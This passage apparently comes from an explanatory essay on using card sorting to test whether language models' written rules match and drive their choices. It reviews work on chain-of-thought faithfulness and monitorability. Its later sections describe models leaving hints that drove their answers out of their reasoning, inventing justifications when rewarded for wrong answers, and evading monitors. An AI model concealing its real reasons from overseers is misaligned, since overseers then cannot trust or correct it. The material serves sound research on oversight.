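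Answering the question is easier than sorting the card, though, because "Where do the trucks go?" mentions only shape, while the blue truck also has a colour, which matches the wrong picture. A correct answer shows that the child can recall the new rule, but not that they can use it when the old rule gives a different answer. Blackwell mentions a similar result with six-year-olds, who had to switch from judging a speaker's mood by the words to judging it by the tone of voice. They could answer questions about the new rule but still went by the words.

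Forgetting doesn't seem to explain such gaps. In an earlier experiment, *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* (1991), children of about 32 months did better on a test of knowledge than on a sorting task, and a version of the task that supported their memory didn't help, though each group had only 12 children. Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003), in *The development of executive function in early childhood*, attribute children's progress to being able to formulate and use more complex rules as they get older.

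A language model that has just written "the rule is shape" also has the rule in its context, but the children's results suggest that this may not be enough for it to apply the rule. However, an adult told the children the rule, while a player of the Wisconsin test has to find it first.

### Four combinations

Suppose the feedback has already ruled out colour and number, so the rule must be shape. The new card shows one green cross. It would go with the green stars if sorted by colour, the yellow crosses if sorted by shape, and the red triangle if sorted by number.

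| Stated rule | Choice | Is the stated rule right? | Is the choice right? | Does the stated rule fit the choice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shape | yellow crosses | yes | yes | yes |
| shape | green stars | yes | no | no |
| number | yellow crosses | no | yes | no |
| number | red triangle | no | no | yes |
| number | green stars | no | no | no |

The stated rule and the choice can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table has five rows because it splits the case where both are wrong. In the fourth row, the player applies a wrong rule correctly. In the fifth, the choice doesn't follow from the player's wrong rule.

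The three-year-olds belong in the second row. A player in the third row might have repeated an earlier match without using any rule.

The last column is the agreement measure from the section on working out the followed rule. The two columns before it can't replace it. An examiner who counts only correct rules and correct choices would rank the fourth row last, although its text may accurately report how the player chose. On an ambiguous card, a wrong rule can also lead to the right choice.

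### Good rules badly applied

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 found large gaps between how well models stated rules and how well they applied them. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the scores are out of date, but the studies show what can cause such gaps.

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, gave GPT-4 examples of a hidden rule and had it propose up to five rules at a time. A program checked each proposal against the examples. GPT-4 then saw where its best rule had failed and tried again, for up to three rounds. In one set of tasks, the examples were 14 made-up commands with the sequences of words they stood for. When a program applied GPT-4's final rules to new commands, it got all of them right in 85% of the tasks. When GPT-4 applied the rules itself, the figure fell almost to zero, and asking it to reason step by step didn't close the gap.

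This measure is strict, because a single mistake fails the whole task. A model that applies a rule correctly 80% of the time would get ten commands in a row right only 11% of the time. The commands also required several nested steps. In card sorting, applying a rule takes one comparison between the new card and the key cards, so a model has far fewer chances to make a mistake. A gap as large as GPT-4's would therefore be surprising, at least with a capable model and cards described in words.

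### Good answers without a good rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, found the opposite pattern. They showed models a few lists of digits, each paired with the list that a hidden rule produced from it. One rule replaces the first two of three numbers with the sum of the last two, so that 3, 4, 7 becomes 11, 11, 7. In separate questions, the models had to state the rule or give the result for a new list.

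With five examples and lists of five digits, Claude 3.5 stated the rule correctly 22% of the time but gave the right result 65% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 35% and 58%. GPT-4's gap was much smaller, at 58% and 63%. With lists of eight digits, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly slightly more often than it gave the right result.

Stating a whole rule could be harder than getting one result right. To check this, Li and colleagues changed one of the examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 50% to 13% when stating rules and from 66% to 15% when giving results. They conclude that the two tasks are about equally difficult. The check shows that the models weren't guessing, since their answers depended on the examples. But it doesn't rule out that a model could get the right result for a particular list from a partly wrong rule.

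Their other explanation is that the models reason from similar examples. If a model has seen that 3, 3, 7 becomes 10, 10, 7, it can work out the result for 3, 4, 7 without a general rule. GPT-4o gave the right result 84% of the time when it had five examples close to the new list in every position, and 49% of the time when the examples were far from it in every position.

A model sorting cards could use the same shortcut by finding an earlier card that differs from the new one in a single feature and repeating the match that was right for it. This works unless the differing feature is the one the rule uses. If each of the three features is equally likely to differ, and the rule hasn't changed in between, the model will be right two times out of three without using a rule, whatever rule it states.

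Another result suggests that the rules a model writes can affect its answers. In a different test, GPT-4o got 76% of new lists right when it answered directly, but 56% when it first had to write a rule and then apply it. Its rules were correct 46% of the time under either prompt, so the drop would make sense if writing a rule made the model rely on it even when the rule was wrong. The gap between a model's stated rules and its answers may therefore be smaller when it writes the rule just before answering, as in card sorting with chain-of-thought prompting, than when an experimenter asks for each separately.

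### Explaining one's own classifications

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, asked whether a model that had learned a rule could state it. Each item was a string of five words, labelled "True" or "False" according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'". To find the rule behind the model's own labels, they also tested it on altered items, for example with a word misspelt or in capitals. A model that only approximated the rule would probably fail on some of these.

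The table shows averages over the three types of rule that each model classified best.

| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels on ordinary items | 99% | 100% |
| Labels on altered items | 90% | 93% |
| Picking the rule from two options | 45% | 100% |
| Stating the rule freely | 7% | 72% |

GPT-3 labelled items nearly as well as GPT-4 but could hardly state a rule, and it did no better than chance when choosing the rule from two options. Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on ten types of rule until it labelled over 90% of both ordinary and altered items correctly, but it still stated none of the rules. Even after training on correct explanations of other rules, it never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten types.

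Even a correct statement of the rule would not have proved that GPT-3 was reporting how it labelled the items. The model could have written the most likely description of the examples, regardless of how it had produced its labels. Sherburn and colleagues therefore treat a correct statement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Several rules can also fit the same labels. A model that seems to use the rule "contains 'lizard'" might be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and its labels would differ only for an item that contained "zyrpluk" but not "lizard". Card sorting largely avoids this problem as long as the model considers only the three rules it has been told about.

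### Wrong rules that fit the model's own answers

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) comes closest of these studies to measuring agreement in a card-sorting test. GPT-4 saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, such as "medium blue rectangle", and a hidden rule determined which of them counted as "wudsy". For each new set, GPT-4 had to state the rule it had inferred from the earlier sets and then label the objects. It then received the correct labels. Each of the 112 rules had 25 sets.

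Loo and colleagues turned the stated rules into computer code and checked whether the code gave the same labels as GPT-4. They corrected the code by hand for all 34 rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", and for a sample of the other 78 rules, which compare an object with the rest of its set (e.g. "the only blue object").

| Measure | Simpler rules | Rules that compare objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
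| GPT-4's labels that fit its stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Known labels that the stated rule accounts for | 90.1% | 76.6% |
| Correct labels in the last quarter | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Final stated rule equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 0% |

GPT-4's stated rules were often wrong, but its labels nearly always fitted them. When the true rule was "blue or small", GPT-4 ended up with "small triangles or rectangles", which accounts for 70% of the known labels. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", it settled on "small blue circle", which accounts for 98%. GPT-4 could therefore explain its labels, though someone who scored only the correctness of its rules would conclude that it couldn't. It hadn't found most of the simpler rules, though its labels alone might suggest that it had.

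High agreement is partly a side effect of accuracy, because accurate labels and an accurate rule will usually agree. Even if their errors were unrelated, labels and stated rules with these accuracies would agree about 85% of the time for the simpler rules and about 60% for the rules that compare objects. Both figures are rough, because the two accuracies come from different sets of objects. The 95.5% agreement for the rules that compare objects is therefore the more impressive result, since GPT-4 often mislabeled these objects and its wrong labels matched its stated rule.

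Loo and colleagues infer that the rule and the labels come from the same representation in the model. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels, so it could instead have labelled the objects by applying the rule it had written. Having to state a rule may also have changed how it labelled. On the simpler rules, it labelled 98.7% of the late objects correctly when it didn't state a rule and 93.4% when it did.

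For card sorting, the result makes it more plausible that a capable model's choices will closely match its stated rule if it states the rule just before choosing. However, Loo and colleagues' hidden rules never changed, so GPT-4 had no old habit to overcome, unlike the three-year-olds, who failed when the rule changed.

### Stating and using rules in an adventure game

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied rules that take several steps to apply. In their text game, *Hero's Journey*, a warrior has to defeat a guardian. A hidden rule uses the guardian's class and role to determine which weapon the warrior needs or which extra steps the warrior must take. The model reads enough accounts of earlier journeys to work out the rule, along with four irrelevant accounts. It then has to travel to the right places, buy the weapon and fight. Six models played eight types of task, each in 20 versions.

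The models also had to describe the hidden rule in their own words. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, marked each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the table below shows the average mark on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people also rated 99 of the descriptions, and their ratings matched Qwen3.5-27B's about as closely as they matched each other's.

The score for playing is the share of games won, multiplied by the efficiency of the wins. If *n* is the number of attempts that would be enough to try every option, and the model wins on attempt *t*, its efficiency is

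(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

Winning at once scores 1, and winning only on the last possible attempt scores 0. With five options, a win on the third attempt scores about 0.17. (The worked example in the paper gives 0.42 for this case, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

The two scores had a correlation of 0.54 across the 48 model-task pairs, where 1 would mean that the pairs ranked in exactly the same order on both scores. Among the seven people who played, the correlation was 0.85. For models, it was 0.72 on the weapon tasks but only 0.36 on the tasks with extra steps, a correlation that could easily be due to chance.

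Examples of all four combinations appear among the averages:

| Model and task | Playing score | Rule score | People's playing and rule scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, class sets the weapon's size and role its colour | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75, 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, class sets the extra step and role its place in the order | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, class sets the weapon's size, except for one role | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.78, 1.00 |
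| Olmo 3.1 32B, class decides whether role sets the extra step or its place | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62, 0.57 |

In the third row, Gemini plays fairly well without ever describing the rule even partly correctly. This is less surprising given that the task has only four weapon sizes. By the published formula, a player who tried them in random order without repeating any would average about 0.36. Gemini did better than that, so it probably got something useful from the accounts, though not necessarily a rule.

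Zheng and colleagues suggest that models sometimes copy a weapon from the accounts. They tested this by giving two models too few accounts to identify the rule. On four tasks, scores rose until there were just enough accounts and then levelled off, as expected of a player who infers the rule. On one weapon task, scores were highest when there were too few accounts and then fell, in line with the success rate of a player who picks at random from the weapons in the accounts.

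GPT-OSS-120B's second row shows the opposite problem, although a rule score of 0.42 can come largely from partly right descriptions. No model scored above 0.12 for playing this task, so carrying out the steps was probably a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini's scores also support this, rising by 0.10 on weapon tasks and 0.27 on tasks with extra steps when it only had to name the right weapon or procedure in a single reply instead of playing the game. Qwen3.5-27B also did better in a single reply on weapon tasks, but worse on the others.

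The correlation of 0.54 is weak evidence about any particular stated rule, because it compares averages and a generally more capable model is likely to score higher on both measures. It doesn't show whether a model that described the rule wrongly in one version of a task then played by that wrong description. Loo and colleagues compared each label with the rule stated just before it, which is much better evidence on that question. The human figure comes from a small sample, but people who couldn't state the rule generally couldn't play efficiently either, which wasn't true of the models.

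### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose the correct rule is to match by shape, the card shows one green cross, and a model writes "I'm matching by figure" but then chooses the red triangle. An examiner who takes "figure" to mean shape will record a mismatch, because the card's shape matches the yellow crosses.

There are at least three innocent explanations. The model may have misread the cross as a triangle and correctly matched it by shape. It may have read the card correctly but chosen the wrong key card by mistake. Or it may have been sorting by number and described this poorly as "figure", in which case it was using the wrong rule but trying to report it honestly. It is also possible that the model meant shape by "figure" but sorted by number anyway, just as the three-year-olds sorted by colour.

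A second card can separate most of these. A card with four green crosses would match a different key card under each of the three rules, and a model that mistakes crosses for triangles would choose the remaining key card.

| Explanation | Likely choice for four green crosses | Further check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model misreads crosses as triangles | red triangle | The mismatch disappears when the card is in words |
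| The model slipped | yellow crosses | Repeating the first card usually gives the right choice |
| "Figure" means number | blue circles | The model answers "number" when it must name colour, shape or number |
| The model means shape but sorts by number | blue circles | The model answers "shape" to the same question |

The examiner can run these checks on copies of the session so they don't affect the cards that follow. The pattern has to hold over several cards, because a model can make a mistake twice or give a different answer to the same question.

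Hao and colleagues found that models can misread pictures. If a model describes each card before choosing, the examiner can catch these errors. When the choice fits the model's rule for the card as described, the model applied the rule correctly, even if it misread the card.

Bad wording is less of a problem in card sorting than in tasks with open-ended rules, where even a correct rule can look wrong. In one of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, the rule was to remove the last occurrence of each number in a list. GPT-4 stated this correctly, then added something that looks like an exception for numbers that appear more than twice but only repeats the rule. A judge who reads quickly could mark the answer wrong. Loo and colleagues avoided such mistakes by running each rule as code, so in a task with three shapes, "triangle or rectangle" counted as the same rule as "not circle".

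## Testing whether the choice depends on the written hypothesis

A stated rule can match a choice for several reasons. Suppose colour has just failed, and a model writes "I'll try number" and matches four green triangles to the four blue circles. It may have picked the blue circles because it had written "number". It may have settled on them as soon as it read the card, and then written a sentence to fit. Or something earlier in the transcript may have led to both the sentence and the choice, without the sentence affecting the choice. The rule and the choice agree in all three cases, so to find out which explanation is right, an examiner has to change something and see whether the choice changes too.

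### An instruction that changed both words and choices

Hao and colleagues ran an experiment in which the models' written reasoning and their choices changed together. They told their three models to play someone with one of three impairments that often follow damage to the prefrontal cortex: poor goal maintenance (losing track of the task), poor inhibitory control (being unable to suppress distractions and old responses), or poor adaptive updating (being slow to change rules). The models read text descriptions of the cards and wrote out their reasoning, and each model played ten sessions per role.

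The table shows the average number of categories completed and the share of cards sorted correctly, which follows from the published error counts.

| Role | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4.8 (84%) | 4.6 (85%) | 5.0 (87%) |
| poor goal maintenance | 1.9 (68%) | 3.5 (78%) | 3.2 (72%) |
| poor inhibitory control | 1.7 (59%) | 4.2 (78%) | 1.5 (51%) |
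| poor adaptive updating | 3.9 (77%) | 4.3 (83%) | 3.6 (75%) |

When Claude played someone with poor inhibitory control, its perseverative errors rose from 6.3 to 12.8 per session, and its other errors rose from 2.0 to 18.7. Hao and colleagues write that this role impaired performance the most in all three models, but GPT-4o completed fewer categories when it played someone with poor goal maintenance.

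The models' reasoning changed as well. Hao and colleagues report that the models often mentioned irrelevant features of the cards, though they don't give a count. The length of the transcripts changed too. By the last card, Claude's were 24% to 29% longer than in its ordinary sessions, while GPT-4o's were 7% to 9% shorter. (The role-play instruction itself may account for part of Claude's increase.)

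The distracted reasoning in these transcripts may have caused the wrong choices that follow it. But the instruction could instead have changed the models' reasoning text and their choices separately, just as an actor playing a distracted person says distracted things and picks the wrong card because the part calls for both.

To test whether the choice depends on the written hypothesis, an examiner could have the program swap the hypotheses between an ordinary session and a role-play session on a given card. If the choices matched the swapped hypotheses, the text would matter. If they still matched the role, the role-play instruction must have affected the choice in some way other than through the written hypothesis.

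In ordinary sessions too, the written hypothesis and the choice can share a cause. The verdict "wrong" can lead a model both to write "colour failed" and to avoid the colour match. Training is another possible cause. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when an ordinary model reasons because a prompt asks it to, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as the rest of its output. A model might therefore write a sensible hypothesis because sensible explanations did well in training, whether or not it needs one to sort the card.

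### Tampering with the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic described four ways to tamper with written reasoning. They used older models answering multiple-choice questions, but the methods would work with any model whose text an experimenter can edit.

The simplest method is to cut the reasoning off after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and ask for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. The same model can evidently depend on its written reasoning for one kind of question and hardly at all for another, so these figures don't predict what would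 happen in card sorting.

Lanham and colleagues also had a language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to introduce a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. The effect on the answers again varied a lot between sets of questions.

Paraphrasing the reasoning tests whether its exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. It made little difference to accuracy, so the models don't seem to have relied on such information. Finally, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, which gives a model extra computation before its answer but no content. The dots didn't improve accuracy.

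Replacing the model's reasoning with dots would be worth trying in card sorting, because extra computation is one possible explanation for the higher scores that Hao and colleagues found with chain-of-thought prompting. The program would have to replace the reasoning on every card, because the model could still read its earlier hypotheses if the program replaced only the latest reply.

Inserted mistakes are harder to interpret. Suppose the examiner changes the hypothesis to "the rule is colour" just after colour has failed. A capable model may notice the contradiction, write "but colour was wrong last time", and choose the card it would have chosen anyway. Its choice would then stay the same because it read the text carefully, not because it ignored it. An unchanged choice also means little if the model picks the green stars regardless of what it has written.

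Lanham and colleagues found that, on most of the questions, larger models depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones did. Later work with newer models mostly concerns monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing, for example by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. That is discouraging for card sorting because the task needs a reply of only two or three sentences.

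Training can also strengthen the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. This is measured by mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The training made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even when nobody had deliberately made the model's reasoning less useful first. A test result for one model may therefore not hold for the next version.

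Mutual information can't identify the cause because it is symmetric. If shape and number are equally likely and a model's hypothesis always matches its choice, the hypothesis and the choice each carry one bit of information about the other, whichever came first in the model's processing.

### A swap test for card sorting

This section proposes a test that none of the card-sorting studies covered so far includes. The test uses the moment just after the first error following a rule change, when a sensible player could try either of two rules.

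1. The model has been sorting by colour. The rule changes, the model sorts one more unambiguous card by colour, and the verdict is "wrong". Shape and number are still possible.
2. The program deals four green triangles. Colour would send this card to the green stars, shape to the red triangle and number to the blue circles.
3. The model writes its hypothesis, for example "The rule is now number". The program stops it there.
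4. The program makes two copies of the session. It leaves the sentence alone in one copy and changes "number" to "shape" in the other. The model then finishes both replies.

If the choice depends on the written hypothesis, the model should pick the blue circles in the unchanged copy and the red triangle in the swapped one. The copies differ in a single word, so nothing earlier in the transcript can explain a consistent difference in the choices. Shape fits the feedback as well as number does, so the swapped hypothesis isn't a mistake that the model might correct.

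The program has to stop the model before it writes its justification, because a sentence such as "the new card has four figures" would still point to the blue circles after the swap. Observations that come before the hypothesis can also reveal the rule, and the examiner should leave out sessions where they do.

Here are invented results for four models, with 200 pairs of copies per model. The effect of the swap is the difference between the first two columns of results.

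| Invented model | Sentence unchanged: choice fits the original rule | Sentence swapped: choice fits the original rule | Sentence swapped: choice fits the new rule | Effect of the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 192 (96%) | 8 (4%) | 186 (93%) | 92 points |
| B | 190 (95%) | 184 (92%) | 12 (6%) | 3 points |
| C | 194 (97%) | 82 (41%) | 110 (55%) | 56 points |
| D | 104 (52%) | 96 (48%) | 100 (50%) | 4 points |

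Models A, B and C would be almost indistinguishable by agreement, which is between 95% and 97% for all three. The swap separates them.

Model A nearly always follows the written sentence, even when the examiner has changed it, so its choice can depend on the text. This doesn't prove that the model needed its own sentence to make its choice in the unchanged copy. It may already have been likely to choose number before it wrote anything, and the swapped sentence may have overridden that tendency.

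Another possibility is that model A may treat whatever rule appears in that position as an instruction. The examiner can test this by replacing the written rule with "colour", which has just failed. If the model goes back to sorting by colour, it is following the written rule regardless of the feedback. If it rejects that rule and tries shape or number, it is checking the rule against the earlier feedback.

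Model B applies its original rule whether or not the sentence is altered. A 3-point difference across 200 pairs could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the sentence affects the choice. Model B's text may still be accurate, since the model could have chosen to sort by number before writing and then reported that choice correctly. Alternatively, it may have detected a problem with the altered sentence, in which case the rest of its reply might contain a correction.

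For model C, the sentence may decide the choice completely on some cards and not at all on others, or it may shift the odds on every card. Having the model finish the same swapped copy twenty times would help show which is true. Nearly all twenty choices would be the same in the first case, and they would be mixed in the second.

Model D chooses between shape and number more or less at random, so its two copies would make different choices about half the time even though the sentence has no effect. An examiner who only counted how often the choice changes could mistake this for dependence on the text. The examiner therefore has to compare rates instead.

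Such noise also affects other intervention tests. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code that includes a filter for cases dominated by noise. A card-sorting examiner could do something similar by having the model finish the unchanged copy several times and setting aside cards on which the choice keeps varying. The final count should come from new runs, because some cards would pass the filter only because the model happened to be consistent on them, and reusing those runs would make the unchanged sentence look more reliable than it is.

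The test takes moderate effort. A model that sorts well produces at most five of these moments in a 64-card session, so 200 pairs need at least forty sessions. The examiner must also be able to edit a reply halfway through and have the model continue from there, which is harder to arrange. Anyone can do this with an open model, but the company behind a closed one may not allow it.

### Changing what the text calls decisive

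An examiner can also keep the text the same and change the situation it describes. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind in a broader argument that developers should train models for self-consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues want developers to judge related responses together, because a model can give two answers that look fine separately but contradict each other.

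In their test, a model receives a prompt *p*, writes reasoning *c* and gives an answer *a*. The examiner then builds a second prompt, *p*′, by changing something that the reasoning treated as decisive, and obtains a new answer, *a*′. The score is

*φ* = 0 if *c* explains the difference between *a* and *a*′, and −1 if it doesn't

Pres and colleagues define the test but don't report any measurements with it.

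This test would be easy to apply to card sorting. Suppose a model matches four green triangles to the four blue circles and writes that the rule is number and the card has four figures. The examiner goes back to the moment before the card appeared and deals three green triangles instead. If the written reasoning correctly identified what determined the choice, the model should now choose the three yellow crosses. A model that was only repeating an earlier match would choose the blue circles again.

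The examiner should also change something that the reasoning implies doesn't matter. If the card shows four yellow triangles, the model should still choose the blue circles. If it chooses the yellow crosses, colour affected its choice.

The feedback can also decide the model's choice. If the model writes that it is giving up colour because the last match was wrong, the examiner can change that verdict to "right". The model should then continue with colour. This would test its stated reason for changing rules, whereas a new card tests only which rule it changed to.

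The model may write a new hypothesis when it sees the new card. Just after colour has failed, it could reasonably try number in the first session and shape in the second. If it then matches three green triangles to the red triangle, its first explanation may still have been true. The examiner can avoid this problem by copying the hypothesis "the rule is now number" into the second session, or by running the second session many times and looking only at replies that state the same rule.

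The examiner can use the copied hypothesis to test whether the model applies the rule to another card, and fresh replies to test whether the model's account of its choices still holds when it has to start again.

A model can pass the counterfactual test even if its choice doesn't depend on the text. Model B in the invented results might settle on sorting by number before writing, say so, and then choose by number on every altered card. Its text would be a faithful report, even though swapping the sentence had no effect on its choice. The swap test measures whether the text influences the choice, while the counterfactual test measures whether the text predicts how the choice would change when the cards do. Someone who wants to use hypotheses to predict a model's behaviour may care more about the counterfactual test.

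However, if the examiner changes only the factors in the model's explanation, the counterfactual test will not detect other influences on the model's choice.

Pres and colleagues also suggest using such scores in training, so that a model's explanations come to fit its behaviour. They warn that a model could score well on consistency in useless ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend combining consistency with the ordinary training goals. In card sorting, this would mean rewarding correct matches as well, because a model that always wrote "colour" and always sorted by colour would be perfectly consistent but would fail after the first rule change.

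### Reading a choice before the model writes

The tests so far use only the model's text and choices. With access to a model's internals, researchers can look for a choice before the model writes anything. As the model reads the transcript and the new card, it computes many numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that predicts something from these numbers, such as which key card the model will choose.

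For card sorting, researchers would record the activations just before the model starts its reply, train a probe on some sessions to predict the choice, and test it on others. They would have to use cards that follow the first error after a rule change, because on most other cards the transcript alone predicts the choice. When shape and number are equally likely, guessing is right half the time, so a probe that was right 90% of the time would show that the activations already contained information about the choice before the model wrote its hypothesis.

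Even if a probe could predict the model's choice before the model wrote its hypothesis, the hypothesis could still affect that choice. The probe may have detected that the model was about to write "number", and the model may still have needed to write the word to choose the blue circles. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it.

Activation patching comes closer to showing that a model uses a piece of information. Researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model completing "Paris is the capital of". If researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and the answer changes from France to Italy, the replaced activations carried the information about the country.

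A card-sorting version could test whether early activations affect the choice only through the written hypothesis or also by another route. Researchers would take a run in which the model goes on to write "number" and patch in early activations from a run in which it goes on to write "shape". If both the hypothesis and the choice changed to shape, the early activations would matter, but perhaps only because they changed what the model wrote. The researchers would then repeat the patch while forcing the model to write "number" as before. If it still chose by shape, the early activations must have affected the choice by a route other than the written hypothesis.

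Both methods need an open model, but many of the open models that de Langis and colleagues tested sorted the cards so badly that they may have had no settled choice for the methods to detect.

### Models that need less writing

Models can make a growing number of choices without written reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied what makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. They used two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains.

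Models solved more problems without writing out their reasoning when their base model was better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as could training on text from other models. Pachocki and colleagues call the two measures imperfect but expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

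Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word fragment that comes next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next fragment rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 45% or more.

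These apparently small steps seem to go with large differences in what a model can do without written reasoning. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with more of this ability. Kennedy and Nowak's card-sorting results fit this pattern, since with direct answering GPT-4 sorted well and GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differed in many other ways.

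If a model can easily sort without writing, an examiner will find little benefit from writing to measure. Even an ideal player's error count varies by several errors from session to session through luck. If a model averaged 9 errors when answering directly and 8.5 with written reasoning, detecting the difference would take a great many sessions, and the difference would hardly matter.

Agreement would probably be close to 100% for such a model, because it could work out the rule internally and then use it for both the sentence and the choice. Cutting the reasoning short would change almost nothing. The swap test could still have a large effect, because shape and number fit the feedback equally well, so the model would have no reason to reject the rule in the sentence. But that would only show that the model uses a written hypothesis when there is one, not that it needs one to sort the card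 equally well.

An examiner could ask a model to deliberately name the wrong one of the two remaining rules while sorting as well as it can. A model that needs its written hypothesis to choose correctly should find this difficult. If a model did it without extra errors, that would show that it can keep its real rule out of the text, but not that it does so when nobody asks.

Making the task harder might restore the model's need to write down its hypothesis, but adding another feature isn't enough. Going from three rules to four only raises an ideal player's average number of errors after each change from 1.5 to 2. A better option might be a rule that depends on the previous card, such as sorting by colour after a red card and by shape after any other. The model and the examiner would then both have many more possibilities to keep track of, and the examiner could no longer tell from a single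 choice which rule the model had followed.

Before using either version for these tests, the examiner should have the model sort the same cards with written reasoning switched off. If its score hardly drops, that version is too easy to show much about whether the model needs its written hypotheses.

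## Influences on a choice that the written reasoning leaves out

A model can follow the rule it has written down and still leave out why it picked that rule. Suppose colour has just failed and the model writes "I'll try shape". Number fits the feedback just as well, so something other than the feedback led the model to pick shape. It may have been chance, or that shape sends the new card to the key card at the top of the list, or to the one that was right two cards ago. The stated rule would match the choice, and changing "shape" to "number" in the text might well change the choice too, but neither result would show why the model wrote "shape".

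Researchers look for unstated influences by introducing one themselves and checking whether the model mentions it. This method carries over to card sorting, but the percentages from the main studies don't, because those studies used multiple-choice questions.

### Planting a hint

A hint test has four steps.

1. The examiner asks a question and records the model's answer.
2. The examiner asks it again with a cue that favours a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
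3. The examiner keeps only the cases in which the answer moves to C.
4. In those cases, the examiner counts how often the reasoning mentions the professor.

The examiner changed only the cue, so the cue probably caused the new answer, although a model can also give different answers to the same question. If the cue did cause the change, reasoning that never mentions it leaves out a cause of the answer.

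In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a method for testing whether models' explanations mention cues that shift their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes cues such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers, or an answer credited to an authority. The cues shifted the models' answers on a set of reasoning tasks, but the explanations never mentioned them. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* presents this as evidence against the simple view that a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. If that view were right, similar reasoning should lead to similar answers, with or without the cue. Turpin and colleagues compared texts as the models wrote them, whereas Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning.

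### Models rewarded for wrong answers

In April 2025, Anthropic published a test in which two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, were given hints. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata containing an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there.

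Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then tried to make Claude's reasoning more faithful by training an earlier version of the model on hard mathematics and coding problems, where it would need its reasoning more. The rate at which the model mentioned hints rose at first, by 63% in relative terms on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

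In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to use the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often invented reasons why the wrong answer was right. In Anthropic's example, a question about which food or condition increases cancer risk comes with a hint pointing to fish, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

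During a card-sorting session, the words "right" and "wrong" become part of the transcript but don't change the network. If a developer trained a model on thousands of sessions and rewarded correct matches, the model might learn regularities in how the program deals cards or changes rules, while still writing sensible sentences about colour and shape.

Anthropic points out that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, and that it might be harder for a model to leave out its real reasons on a task that required writing. Card sorting did require written reasoning for the models that Hao and colleagues tested. But picking one of two equally good rules takes no reasoning, so a cue could still influence that choice without appearing in the text.

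### Twelve newer models

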